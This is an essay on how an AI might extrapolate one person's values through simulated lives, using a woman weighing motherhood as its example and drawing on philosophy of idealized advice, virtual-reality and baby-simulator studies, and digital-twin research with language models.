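Spread is how unpredictable a wish is, or how much it varies between possible futures. Yudkowsky's example is whether you will want a banana tomorrow. An AI might predict with certainty that you will or that you won't, or it might only be able to assign a 30% chance. The uncertainty could come from quantum randomness, missing information, or calculations the AI cannot finish.

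Muddle is self-contradiction. A person is muddled about the banana if she would stop wanting it once she had it, but complain if she didn't get it. Ana would be muddled about motherhood if she would regret having a child and also regret not having one.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person as she is now. The distance is short for reliable childcare, because Ana would readily agree that a mother wants it. It is medium if she would need a lot of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in hindsight, and long if she would find the wish incomprehensible. A distant wish can still have little spread, since nearly every simulated mother might share a value that the real Ana cannot understand. The simulated mothers might also split evenly over which city to live in, even though a preference for a city is easy to explain.

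To show how large spread can become, Yudkowsky brings back Fred, the man who wanted the diamond, as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could say what he wanted the code of a safe AI to look like. Yudkowsky then imagines different branches of Fred's future in which he completes that education. These Freds "would probably write different AIs", even though none of them is a faulty copy. An AI that simulated only one of them would get a definite answer and no sign that the others disagreed. Some of Fred's wishes are much easier to extrapolate. For example, he already would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

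A person's wish to improve can increase or reduce the spread among the simulated lives. It can increase the spread if he has not decided what kind of person to be, since that may leave millions of smaller decisions open as well. It can reduce the spread if becoming a better person would settle a choice. For example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

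Spread and distance are why Yudkowsky says uncertain extrapolations should restrain an AI more than they direct it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering toward one narrow outcome closes off far more of the future than ruling one out does.

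The rule is less helpful when doing nothing also permanently rules out an option. If Ana's AI treats motherhood as the action and childlessness as the cautious default, it will favor childlessness whenever the simulated Anas disagree. But if Ana waits long enough, she will no longer be able to have a child, so the AI should take a warning against childlessness as seriously as a warning against motherhood.

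### When both choices look right afterward

Suppose the AI simulates 1,000 lives in which Ana has a child and 1,000 in which she does not, and finds out at the end which choice each simulated Ana favors. In both groups, most favor the life they have had. Of those with a child, 720 favor having one, and of those without, 810 favor not having one.

Of the 2,000 simulated people, 910 favored having a child and 1,090 were against it. If the AI had simulated twice as many lives with a child, and the proportions within each group had stayed the same, the majority would have favored having a child.

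| Runs with a child | Runs without | For having a child | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 910 (45.5%) | 1,090 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,630 (54.3%) | 1,370 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 (36.7%) | 1,900 |

If *w* is the share of runs that include a child, the share of all simulated Anas who favor having one is:

0.72*w* + 0.19(1 − *w*)

This passes 50% when *w* is about 58.5%. By changing *w*, the AI could get any result from 19% to 72% without learning anything new about Ana. Adding more runs would make the 72% and 81% estimates more precise but would not show which *w* to use.

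Even if the AI runs every option equally often, the result depends on how it lists the options. If it treated no child, one child, two children and three children as four options and ran each 1,000 times, three-quarters of the runs would include a child. With the same proportions, about 59% of the simulated Anas would favor having one. The AI could instead match *w* to the real Ana's likely behavior. If it thought there was a 70% chance that she would have a child, 56% would favor it. But then it would be recommending a child partly because it expected her to have one, and if the recommendation made her more likely to have one, a larger share of the simulated Anas would favor it in the next count.

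The AI can learn more by comparing the runs in pairs. Because it reuses the same random seeds, each life with a child has a counterpart without one in which the same recessions and illnesses occur. Of the 1,000 mothers, 720 favor having a child, and at most 190 of them can have a counterpart who agrees. In at least 530 pairs, therefore, each woman prefers the choice made in her own life. The exact number depends on how many pairs are muddled, meaning that each woman prefers the other's choice. If 50 are, the results are:

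| What the two women in a pair favor | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each favors her own life | 580 |
| Both favor not having a child | 230 |
| Both favor having a child | 140 |
| Each favors the other's life | 50 |

Most of the disagreement, then, comes from the choice itself, not from muddle or bad luck. CEV would respond to this kind of spread by leaving the options open until people had decided, but that would leave the decision to Ana, who asked the AI because she could not decide.

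### Could one woman live both lives and compare them?

If counting cannot settle the matter, perhaps one simulated Ana could live both lives and report which was better. The philosopher David Sobel raised the best-known difficulties with this idea in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). The paper argues that theories like Railton's, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she were fully informed, are unworkable.

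His argument starts from the claims that some lives can be judged properly only by someone who has experienced them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A woman who has raised Leo cannot then find out what it is like never to have been a mother. Sobel thought the most plausible solution would be amnesia. Ana would live one life, lose all memory of it, and live the next as if it were her first. After the last one, she would get all her memories back and compare the lives. Sobel raised four objections, one about fully informed advisors in general and the other three about what living all those lives would do to a person.

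He called the general problem "too many voices". A fully informed Ana may want different things at 40 and at 60, and so might give different advice. Listening only to the 60-year-old would be arbitrary. Combining the advice from both ages requires comparing how strongly she wants something at each age, which is much like comparing the desires of two different people. It would take a separate argument to show that her advice at the two ages would agree.

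Distorted recollection arises when the amnesia ends. Suppose Ana remembers both an ordinary evening with her son and eight years without him. She no longer has the point of view from which she lived that evening, so it may now seem tedious or unbearably precious, though at the time it seemed neither.

Living many lives and then remembering them all at once might also drive Ana insane. One could require that the advisor be sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her would go insane, in which case no suitable advisor exists.

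Finally, an advisor who has known near-perfect lives might conclude that the real Ana would be better off dead. Sobel compares this to how people might see their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. They might judge their lives by how much they had lost and overlook how good their lives still were.

Connie Rosati, another philosopher, questioned whether such an advisor would still speak for the person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article from the same year, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. But if the person herself has no empathy, she may care no more about the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of her would order. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind theories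 that base well-being on desire: the ends used to judge a life must not be completely alien to the person's own.

Rosati also doubted that the advisor was possible. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes while trying both. But it takes a different kind of person to fully appreciate a life of close attention to others than to appreciate a life of resolute indifference to them. To appreciate both, the advisor would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

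Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. We would also have to find out from people whether they would care about an advisor's wishes. Rosati herself was unsure how strong the worry about identity was. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Rosati allowed that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor's point of view addresses the concerns that made someone seek advice. Beaulieu (1997) answers a related objection of Rosati's by counting people's ideals among their motivations. If Ana already wants to become more patient, a more patient advisor is closer to what she cares about than her present temper suggests.

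Sobel later became more hopeful. In 2005, David Enoch had asked why theories that base a person's good on her desires should correct those desires at all. We repair a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, but on these theories a person's good does depend on her desires. Sobel answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that the correction is meant to make people respond to an option as it really is. Ice cream tasters clean their palates and vary the order of the flavors for the same reason. By this standard, Ana's AI can give less weight to some runs, such as one in which a simulated Ana is glad to be childless only because she wrongly believes that her partner would have left her. But many of the simulated Anas will have understood their lives correctly and will still disagree.

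When Sobel reprinted his 1994 paper in his 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, he added a postscript suggesting two ways to avoid putting every life into one mind. An advisor could compare possible lives two at a time, without comparing every life with every other. Or each life could get its own score, such as 74% if it satisfied 74% of the person's preferences within it. In a review of the book, Bramble doubts that comparisons in pairs could produce a reasonably detailed ranking. He is also unconvinced by the scores, because he thinks that someone's preferences about her own life are poorly informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have had.

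Comparing lives two at a time would not help Ana much, because the two she cares about, one with a child and one without, are hard to compare. Scoring each life separately avoids the comparison, but each life also shapes the preferences that determine its score, so a simulated Ana who had stopped hoping for much might score 90%.

### A parliament of simulated selves

A group might succeed where a single advisor fails. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who posts on LessWrong as crazy88, examined a version of this idea in 2013, building on a suggestion by Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting at different times and following different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on what to do and trade with one another.

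Members of a parliament can bargain as well as vote, so the outcome can reflect how strongly they hold their preferences. If the AI drew 100 members equally from Ana's two sets of lives, about 46 would favor having a child and 54 would not, so a simple vote would go against it. But suppose the members who favor a child care about that most, while many of the others mainly want Ana to keep her career. They could agree on a plan in which she has a child and her partner takes most of the parental leave. Strength of preference also matters in CEV, where a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

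The parliament gives its members a way to reach a decision without erasing anyone's memory or requiring anyone to recall several lives at once, which might drive them mad. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it may not solve the "better off dead" problem, since members who had lived extraordinary lives might still look down on an ordinary one. In the comments on their essay, Yudkowsky traced that problem to the way people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position. In experiments, losses typically feel about 2 to 2.5 times as large as equal gains. Suppose an advisor whose life scores 90 out of 100 considers a life that scores 50. If losses feel 2.25 times as large, the drop of 40 points feels like a drop of 90, as if that life scored zero. Yudkowsky's remedy is for the AI to remove this distortion from the advisor's judgment, while accounting for the fact that the real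 person will still feel gains and losses this way.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out gaps in their proposal. If some lives can be judged only from experience, no member can compare her life with all the others, so some members may overvalue or undervalue parts of their own lives. Muehlhauser and Williamson could accept some such errors, but they leave open whether the members would collectively know enough.

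Selecting the members is also difficult. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing at random would produce what the essay calls a "vote by the mad". Excluding the insane members requires a standard of sanity from outside the parliament. Ana's AI has the same problem with *w*, because it could still decide many of the votes by choosing how many members come from each set of lives. Trading makes this less serious, since even a small group can win on the issue it cares about most, but trading doesn't help a group with no seats.

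Accuracy may also create a moral problem. A member of the parliament has to remember her life, understand the other members' offers and defend what she loves. Simulating all of that probably requires more detail than predicting whether she would want a promotion, so Muehlhauser and Williamson's worry about creating beings with moral claims is especially serious here.

### Judging future values by present ones

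Both the single advisor and the parliament rely on people who have lived the lives they are judging. In the same comments, Yudkowsky questioned whether such people are always the right judges. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin now. He would prefer the AI to model how he would judge his possible futures by his present values, including whether it would be good to satisfy desires he does not have yet.

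The heroin case is a serious problem for any rule that picks whichever life the simulated people living it approve of most. Suppose 99% of the simulated Anas who became addicted to a drug favored taking it, compared with the 72% who favor having a child after having one and the 81% who favor not having a child after living without one. By that rule, the AI should recommend the drug. Many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and an AI could find this out by asking them. But a drug or a cult that also removed the wish to be free of it would pass that check.

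A person's present values can help decide which of the resulting values should count. At 32, Ana can decide that she would want her love for a child to count but not a craving for a drug, even if she doesn't know what either would feel like. Her values today include views about how she wants to change, just as someone who has never believed in God may hope to find faith.

But it works only for changes Ana can recognize in advance as good or bad. A man with a strong prejudice might want his AI to ignore any future self who had lost it. And if Paul is right about transformative experience, Ana may dismiss a later value only because she cannot yet see what is good about it. Correcting her factual mistakes first, as CEV would, deals with some of these cases. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had moved much of the difficulty into the problem of how an AI can care about a person's future selves without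 adopting all their desires at full strength.

### Who decides which future self counts?

Every method so far requires deciding which changes make someone a better judge and which merely make her different. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that a person can't settle this from facts about her hypothetical selves alone. He criticizes the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealized version of her would value. Many procedures could produce an idealized version, and he finds problems with each way of choosing among them.

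One way to learn a person's values is to give her all the relevant information and see what she wants. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with the galaxy-sized brain needed to hold all that information. This "galaxy Joe" recommends a world full of light bouncing between tiny machines and insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The real Joe cannot understand why, and cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or become an alien. What galaxy Joe wants might also depend on the order in which he learned things, as it might for Fred.

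A person could instead choose a procedure by her present attitudes, but those may conflict, and she would have no way to discover that her choice was a mistake. Choosing by her idealized attitudes is circular, because she would already need a procedure to find out what they were. The resulting self's approval of the procedure isn't enough either. Someone who could brainwash Carlsmith into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him grateful for it. Similarly, the approval of the 720 mothers and the 810 childless women is some evidence that their lives went well, but those lives also shaped what the women approve of.

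In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would say he had seen the truth, but knowing this in advance does not tell him whether to read it. One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked regardless of its content. Carlsmith points out that people also become attached to whichever hometown or family they happen to have. Ana's love for her child would fail the test, since she would probably have loved a different child just as much, but few people would conclude that her love is a kind of brainwashing.

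Carlsmith concludes that people have to create themselves to some extent, and cannot only try to discover who they would become. He treats hypothetical selves as advisors whom a person may trust to different degrees. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and work toward a different ideal. One problem with this position is that Ana might simply listen to the simulated selves who tell her what she wants to hear. Carlsmith admits that he cannot fully explain how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

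Shemmer's partial safeguard is to ask whether an advisor could justify her advice. He imagines that a person's fully informed self converts to a religion, which the evidence permits but does not require. The convert wants the real person to convert too, but from the real person's standpoint that would be unreasonable, even after hearing what the convert wants. Shemmer therefore requires that advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to its recipient or to someone the recipient has good reason to trust, so what an informed self can reasonably recommend is limited by what it can reliably convey.

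By this standard, "have a child, because you will love him" is weak advice to Ana if she cannot know what that love would be worth to her. "Build up your savings first, because most of us who ran out of money regretted it" is much better, because she can understand the reason and check it against her own plans. The standard may be too strict, since it also rules out good advice that nobody could explain to her yet. But it fits Yudkowsky's view that the more distant a wish is, the less it should push someone into something new.

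### What Ana could learn from lives that disagree

Ana's AI should report the two sets of answers separately. It could tell her that 72% of the simulated mothers favored having a child and 81% of the childless women favored not having one, and explain that these figures do not show which life is better. Adding the answers together would hide the most important finding, that her preference would probably depend on her choice.

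Next, the AI could look for values that do not depend on whether Ana has a child. Suppose 94% of the simulated mothers and 91% of the simulated childless women wish they had stayed closer to Ana's sister. Whatever value of *w* the AI used, the combined figure would be between 91% and 94%. Advice to stay close to her sister would also be easy to explain to Ana, and she could act on it before deciding whether to have a child.

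Ana could use the pairs that agree about having a child to learn when one choice is better by the standards of both lives. Suppose she loses her job in a recession in 150 of the 230 pairs where both women favor not having a child, but in only 77 of the other 770. Both women then favor not having a child in about two-thirds of the 227 pairs where she loses her job. Ana could wait until her job was more secure or save more money first. If losing the job made little difference, she would have less reason to delay.

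The AI could also study the 280 mothers who would rather not have had a child and the 190 childless women who wish they had. If many of these mothers had given up work entirely, Ana could plan to keep a part-time job. If many of the childless women had waited for a partner who never felt ready, she could ask her partner now when he expects to be ready. She could use the simulated women's regrets to improve either life she might choose, without having to decide which of them is the better judge of motherhood.

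Even a strong disagreement could be reassuring. Ana may fear that one choice is right and that she will regret the other for the rest of her life. If the simulations are accurate, she has a 28% chance of regretting her choice at 40 if she has a child, and a 19% chance if she doesn't. Those chances are high enough to take seriously, but she would probably be glad of whichever choice she made.

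## Do immersive simulations change what living people value?

Living people can already go through simulated experiences. Schoolgirls look after mechanical babies, and volunteers in virtual reality lose their homes or see a stranger's body in place of their own. If people reliably learned from such simulations what they would learn from the real experience, it would be more plausible that a simulated Ana could learn a mother's values from a simulated child.

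A change counts as evidence only if it lasts and affects what people value, such as what they would give up for someone else, and not only their mood. It also has to go in the same direction as the change the real experience produces. A simulated war might turn volunteers into lifelong pacifists, but it would still be misleading if most real soldiers came home with other views.

### A weekend with a mechanical baby

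One of the few studies to follow people for years tested a program in Perth, Australia, meant to discourage teenage pregnancy. Over six days, girls aged 13 to 15 had four short lessons with a school nurse, filled in a workbook, watched a film of teenage mothers talking about their lives, and looked after a doll at home for 64 hours over a weekend. Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues (2010) describe the doll in *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program delivered in schools*. It copied the sleeping and feeding patterns of a six-week-old baby, cried until the girl fed, changed, burped or rocked it, and recorded any rough handling. It responded only to the girl wearing its matching bracelet, so she could not leave the work to her mother.

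The researchers randomly assigned 57 schools to the program or to ordinary health lessons. They used hospital and abortion clinic records to follow 1,267 girls who took the program and 1,567 who did not, until age 20. According to The Lancet's *Baby simulator programme may make teenage girls more, not less, likely to become pregnant* (2016), 8% of the girls in the program (97) gave birth, compared with 4% of the others (67), and 9% (113) had an abortion, compared with 6% (101). About 17% of the girls in the program became pregnant, compared with 11% of the others. In *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups and still found a 36% higher risk of pregnancy with the program, with a margin of error from 10% to 67%.

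It is less certain that the dolls caused the extra pregnancies. The girls knew whether they would get a doll when they decided whether to join, and 58% agreed to join in the schools with dolls, compared with 45% in the others. Girls who are eager to look after a doll may differ from girls who are not. *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials* compared the two groups on ten characteristics and found statistically significant differences in six. Girls in the comparison group tended to come from better-off families and were less likely to have looked after a baby. Before adjustment, the risk was about 55% higher with the program, so measured differences account for roughly a third of the gap, and unmeasured differences might account for more. Before the trial, the researchers used local health statistics to estimate that about 17% of girls like these would become pregnant without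 the program. That is almost the same as the rate among the girls with dolls, so the comparison group may have had unusually few pregnancies.

The safer conclusion is that a program meant to put girls off early motherhood failed. An earlier pilot with 300 teenagers had looked promising because they leaned toward delaying pregnancy in questionnaires up to three months later. If the researchers had relied on questionnaires again, they might have called the program a success. Ana's AI could make the same mistake if it only asked the simulated Ana what she valued and never watched what she did.

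Nobody knows why the program failed. Barclay (2016), in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies*, repeats two guesses from earlier research, that some girls may have thought a real baby would be easier than the doll and that others may have enjoyed the attention. According to The Conversation's *Electronic baby simulators could increase not decrease teen pregnancy*, the girls in the program who became pregnant were also less likely to have an abortion (53.8% versus 60.1%). The doll might have made motherhood more attractive, but with so few pregnancies the difference could easily be due to chance.

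The doll's designers had concentrated on what keeps people awake, and its crying resembled a real baby's in intensity, frequency and length. But the doll left out most of what makes having a baby hard for a teenager. The girls did not look after it during school hours because it was too disruptive for lessons. They did not have to pay for its food or give up their education, and on Monday they handed it back and received a certificate. The doll also left out what makes motherhood rewarding, because it could not get to know a girl or love her. More realistic crying would not have added any of this.

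### Fifteen minutes of homelessness

Virtual reality immerses people more fully than a doll can, and the virtual Milgram study showed that they may react strongly even when they know nothing is really happening. In *Building long-term empathy*, Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) used it to simulate becoming homeless. Over about 15 minutes, participants sold their belongings to pay rent, lost their apartment anyway, lived in a car until police impounded it, and sheltered overnight on a bus with a man who might steal their backpack. Another group read the same story and imagined it was happening to them.

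The researchers surveyed 117 people immediately afterward and again after two, four and eight weeks. At first, the virtual reality group reported more empathy than the readers, but there was no significant difference in the later surveys. Attitudes toward homeless people became less favorable in both groups, though more slowly in the virtual reality group. Over the eight weeks, that group's average on a nine-point scale fell from 6.56 to 6.35, and the readers' average fell from 6.39 to 6.07. Right after the experience, 49 of 60 people in the virtual reality group signed a petition for affordable housing that would have raised their taxes, compared with 35 of 57 readers. The two groups donated similar amounts to a shelter.

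These results show that the groups differed, but not how much either group's attitudes changed, because the researchers did not report attitudes from before the experience. In a second experiment with 439 people, they added a group who read only facts and statistics about homelessness. This group felt less empathy than the others, but 75% of them signed the petition, compared with 85% after virtual reality and 63% after reading the story. The difference in signing between the facts group and the virtual reality group was small enough to be due to chance.

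The study also didn't address the question Ana's AI has to answer. It measured how people with homes felt about people without them, not whether participants' own priorities had become more like those of someone who has lost a home, who might care more about privacy or safety and less about a career. Even the change in feeling toward others may be narrow. *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which some of the 180 participants experienced a virtual day in another student's life. They became more inclined to consider a partner's point of view only if the partner was that student.

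*Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) combined 85 studies, with 11,746 participants, of virtual reality experiences about people who face hardship or prejudice. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations in the 66 older studies and 0.36 in the 19 newer ones. An effect of 0.44 would put the average participant ahead of about 67% of a comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect on what people did, usually how much they donated, was smaller, at 0.14, which corresponds to about 56%. For homelessness, addiction and other conditions that people often blame on those who have them, it was 0.09.

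All of these figures come from people who had just taken off the headset, because Canet and Marin-Garcia excluded later measurements. There is less evidence on how long the effects last, and it is less encouraging. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* cites a systematic review that found that people share others' emotions more strongly right after virtual reality but return to their earlier level over time.

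### Other bodies and older selves

Virtual reality can also give people a different body. When it moves exactly as they do, they usually come to feel that it is their own, whatever its skin color. Researchers have used this to study implicit racial bias, which they measure with a timed sorting task that shows how readily people associate Black and white faces with good or bad words. In a 2013 experiment, light-skinned people showed less of this bias after a short time in a dark-skinned body. In *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body* (2016), Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater had 90 women follow a virtual tai chi teacher and found that the reduction lasted at least a week.

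Later results are mixed. *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* reports no change in implicit bias, even though participants strongly felt that the virtual body was theirs. Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, found that in an unpleasant scene, white people showed more bias in a Black body. Frisari, Kosic and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality and Implicit Bias*, put 160 Italians through a virtual asylum interview. Bias did not change among those who played a Black applicant from Burkina Faso, but it rose among those who played a white applicant from Ukraine. But *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* found a reduction in bias, as earlier work had.

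None of the failed attempts exactly repeated the 2013 experiment, so they do not show that its result was wrong. Researchers have directly repeated a different method of reducing implicit bias, in which people see admired Black figures and notorious white ones. Kurdi (2024) describes two close replications of this method that found no effect. They were part of a series of seven experiments with nearly 7,000 volunteers.

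The sorting task measures quick associations, which are different from values. A person can be slow to pair a Black face with a good word and still devote her life to racial equality. But the experiments suggest that the same simulated body can have opposite effects in pleasant and unpleasant scenes. Ana's AI would have to choose thousands of such scenes for an eight-year simulation, and a world that was slightly too pleasant might change the simulated Ana in the wrong direction.

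Other simulations show people older versions of themselves. In 2011, Hal Hershfield and colleagues showed participants digitally aged versions of themselves in virtual reality or in pictures. According to *Looking Back From the Future*, seeing an aged picture made people feel 1.1 points more similar to their future selves on a seven-point scale, and they put more of a hypothetical salary into a retirement fund. In a later study, *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, convicted offenders exchanged advice with an older version of themselves and afterward reported less self-defeating behavior. *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference* describes a pilot without a control group, in which about 20 people recovering from addiction still felt more similar to their future selves 30 days later.

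These effects may last longer than a burst of empathy, but they probably do not involve new values. Most people already want enough money in old age, and seeing their own face aged reminds them of it. The face doesn't show what they will care about at 70. Chatbots that play a user's older self add a life story, but a language model has to invent it. A picture of herself at 40 might persuade Ana to take her later interests more seriously, but she could not learn from it whether she would still want the promotion.

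### The first shock

Simulations of disability provide the clearest cases of people learning the wrong thing. In 2015, Arielle Silverman and colleagues had sighted people try to get around while blindfolded, and afterward they judged blind people to be less capable of working and living independently. Herrera and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that simulating blindness made people more concerned about blind people but also spread misinformation and reinforced stereotypes. They also cite an experiment in which participants' attitudes toward people with schizophrenia got worse after listening to 15 minutes of intrusive sounds meant to simulate the condition.

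A blindfold conveys the first few minutes of sudden blindness fairly accurately. *Simulating Macular Degeneration to Investigate Activities of Daily Living* summarizes the objection, from Silverman and others, that a blindfold does not convey what long-term blindness is like, after people have found ways to cope. Someone who has been blind for ten years can cook dinner in a kitchen where a blindfolded visitor can barely find the stove. In *“Sympathy” vs. “Empathy”*, a person who had tried a dyslexia simulation made the same point, saying "with time and practice I could learn to live with it," but the exercise was so short that everyone just felt annoyed.

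Some of these simulations do no harm. *Impact of a Virtual Reality Intervention on Stigma, Empathy, and Attitudes* reports a randomized trial in which mental health workers' attitudes toward patients improved after they experienced simulated psychosis. The control group's attitudes also improved, so the simulated symptoms may have added little.

Most of these simulations show only the beginning of a condition and end before anyone could adapt to it. The girls in Perth spent a few nights with a simulated newborn, and Herrera's participants went through a simulated eviction and the first nights without a home. If the beginning is the worst part, as it often is with blindness, a short simulation makes the condition look worse than it is to live with. If the beginning brings novelty and attention, the condition may look better than it is, as it may have for some of the girls. People can make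 a similar error when they forecast their own feelings.

A simple example shows how large the error could be. Suppose the simulated Ana rates her desire for the promotion out of 100. After the birth, her rating drops by 60 points, of which 10 are permanent and the other 50 fade by half every six months:

*drop after t months* = 10 + 50 × 0.5^(*t*/6)

The drop would be about 56 points after three weeks, 22.5 after a year and 13 after two years. An AI that stopped at three weeks would overestimate the lasting change more than fivefold. Measuring the first few weeks more precisely would not help much, because another woman could have nearly the same first month but a permanent drop of 40 points.

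Researchers who work with living people also have to decide how long to let them get used to a simulation before testing them. *Simulating Macular Degeneration to Investigate Activities of Daily Living* recommends such a period for simulated sight loss but found no clear guidelines on how long it should be.

### How a run would differ

A run can continue for years after the first shock, so if a 15-minute simulation doesn't change someone's values, that is only weak evidence that an eight-year one wouldn't. The volunteers also knew they were in a simulation, could stop at any time, and went home to their families the same day, whereas a simulated Ana who believed her life was real would have no other life to return to.

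A run is also harder to trust than an experiment with living people, because the AI has to simulate how Ana changes as well as her surroundings. In the experiment, only the surroundings are simulated. The participants are real, so researchers do not need to know how people change. Suppose a perfect headset gave volunteers exactly the values that real parents have. This would show that a simulated child can teach a real person, but the AI's model of Ana might still change differently in response to the same child.

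The existing studies also provide little evidence about whether simulated experiences change people in the same direction as real ones. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who had gone through a simulation and people who had gone through the real experience about their own priorities, then compare their answers. Herrera and colleagues, for example, had no comparison group of people who had actually lost their homes.

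Spending longer in a simulation would not make up for the features it lacks. If the girls in Perth had kept their dolls for eight years, they would have become very good at stopping the crying, but they would never have cared for a simulated baby older than six weeks.

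## How well do language models simulate a particular person's values?

Unlike researchers who experiment on living people, Ana's AI would need a model of Ana. The closest existing model is a digital twin, a persona simulation built from data about one real person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions the way that person would. Investors recently put $100 million into Simile, a startup that grew out of one of the first large studies.

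### How a digital twin is made and scored

To make a twin of Ana, researchers would interview her or give her a long questionnaire. The simplest method is to put everything she said into the prompt, the text a language model reads before it answers, and instruct the model to reply as she would. They could also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on answers from her and other people. They would then ask Ana and the twin the same new questions and count how often the answers match.

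*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) used language models to simulate 1,052 Americans based on interviews. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, which produced roughly 6,500 words per person. The simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behavior, and gave the same answer as the real person on about 69% of them.

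When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. Because people are inconsistent, researchers often report normalized accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Suppose Ana answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. Park and colleagues also reported a normalized accuracy of 85%, so their twins matched fewer than 85% of the participants' original answers.

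A high normalized score can also be easy to reach. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. The participants' simulated twins scored 71.7% on questions held back for testing, and the participants scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. Dividing the first score by the second gives a normalized accuracy of about 88%. But the scoring gave credit for near misses, and random guessing scored 59.2%, which is a normalized accuracy of 72%. The twins' score was about 56% of the way from random guessing to the participants' own consistency.

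A better comparison is with a model given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology. Park and colleagues found that this model's normalized accuracy was 71%, so the interview added 14 points. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the best existing estimate of how much an interview adds to a demographic stereotype. It also points out that the test covered only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Nobody asked participants' families whether the twin was convincing, or followed the participants over years.

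### Averages, rankings and individuals

The largest test of digital twins so far was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies and asked their digital twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. A twin's answer scored 1 if it matched the person's exactly and 0.83 if it was one point off on a seven-point scale.

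| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (ordinary model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were about as accurate when given 14 demographic facts about a person as when given hundreds of the person's answers, and the small difference could be due to chance. The correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did too, improved more with the added answers but was still weak.

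Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two people with the same demographics. One rates their feeling of lacking control 2 out of 7, and the other rates it 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on full data might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are wrong by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. However, the first pair gets the average right, while the second pair's average is a point too high. A method can therefore estimate averages well but fail to tell people apart, or the reverse.

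Current models are often good at predicting average answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. On one set of new questions, only about 3% of the answers simulated with Claude Opus 5.5 would have had to change for their distribution to match the real one. Simulated averages are less reliable on unfamiliar material. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer was typically about as far from the real average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be.

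A model can also have a low average error without capturing how individuals differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from text those people had written. Many models did reasonably well by predicting scores close to what people usually get. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

### The best results so far

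In 2026, Park and colleagues revised their study using Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given both a person's interview and survey answers matched 72.8% of that person's General Social Survey answers. Participants matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again, so the simulations' normalized accuracy was about 92%. A much smaller open model, fine-tuned on participants' responses, matched 75.2%, or about 95% after normalization.

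These twins also captured some of what is particular to each person. Simulations given only demographics matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time.

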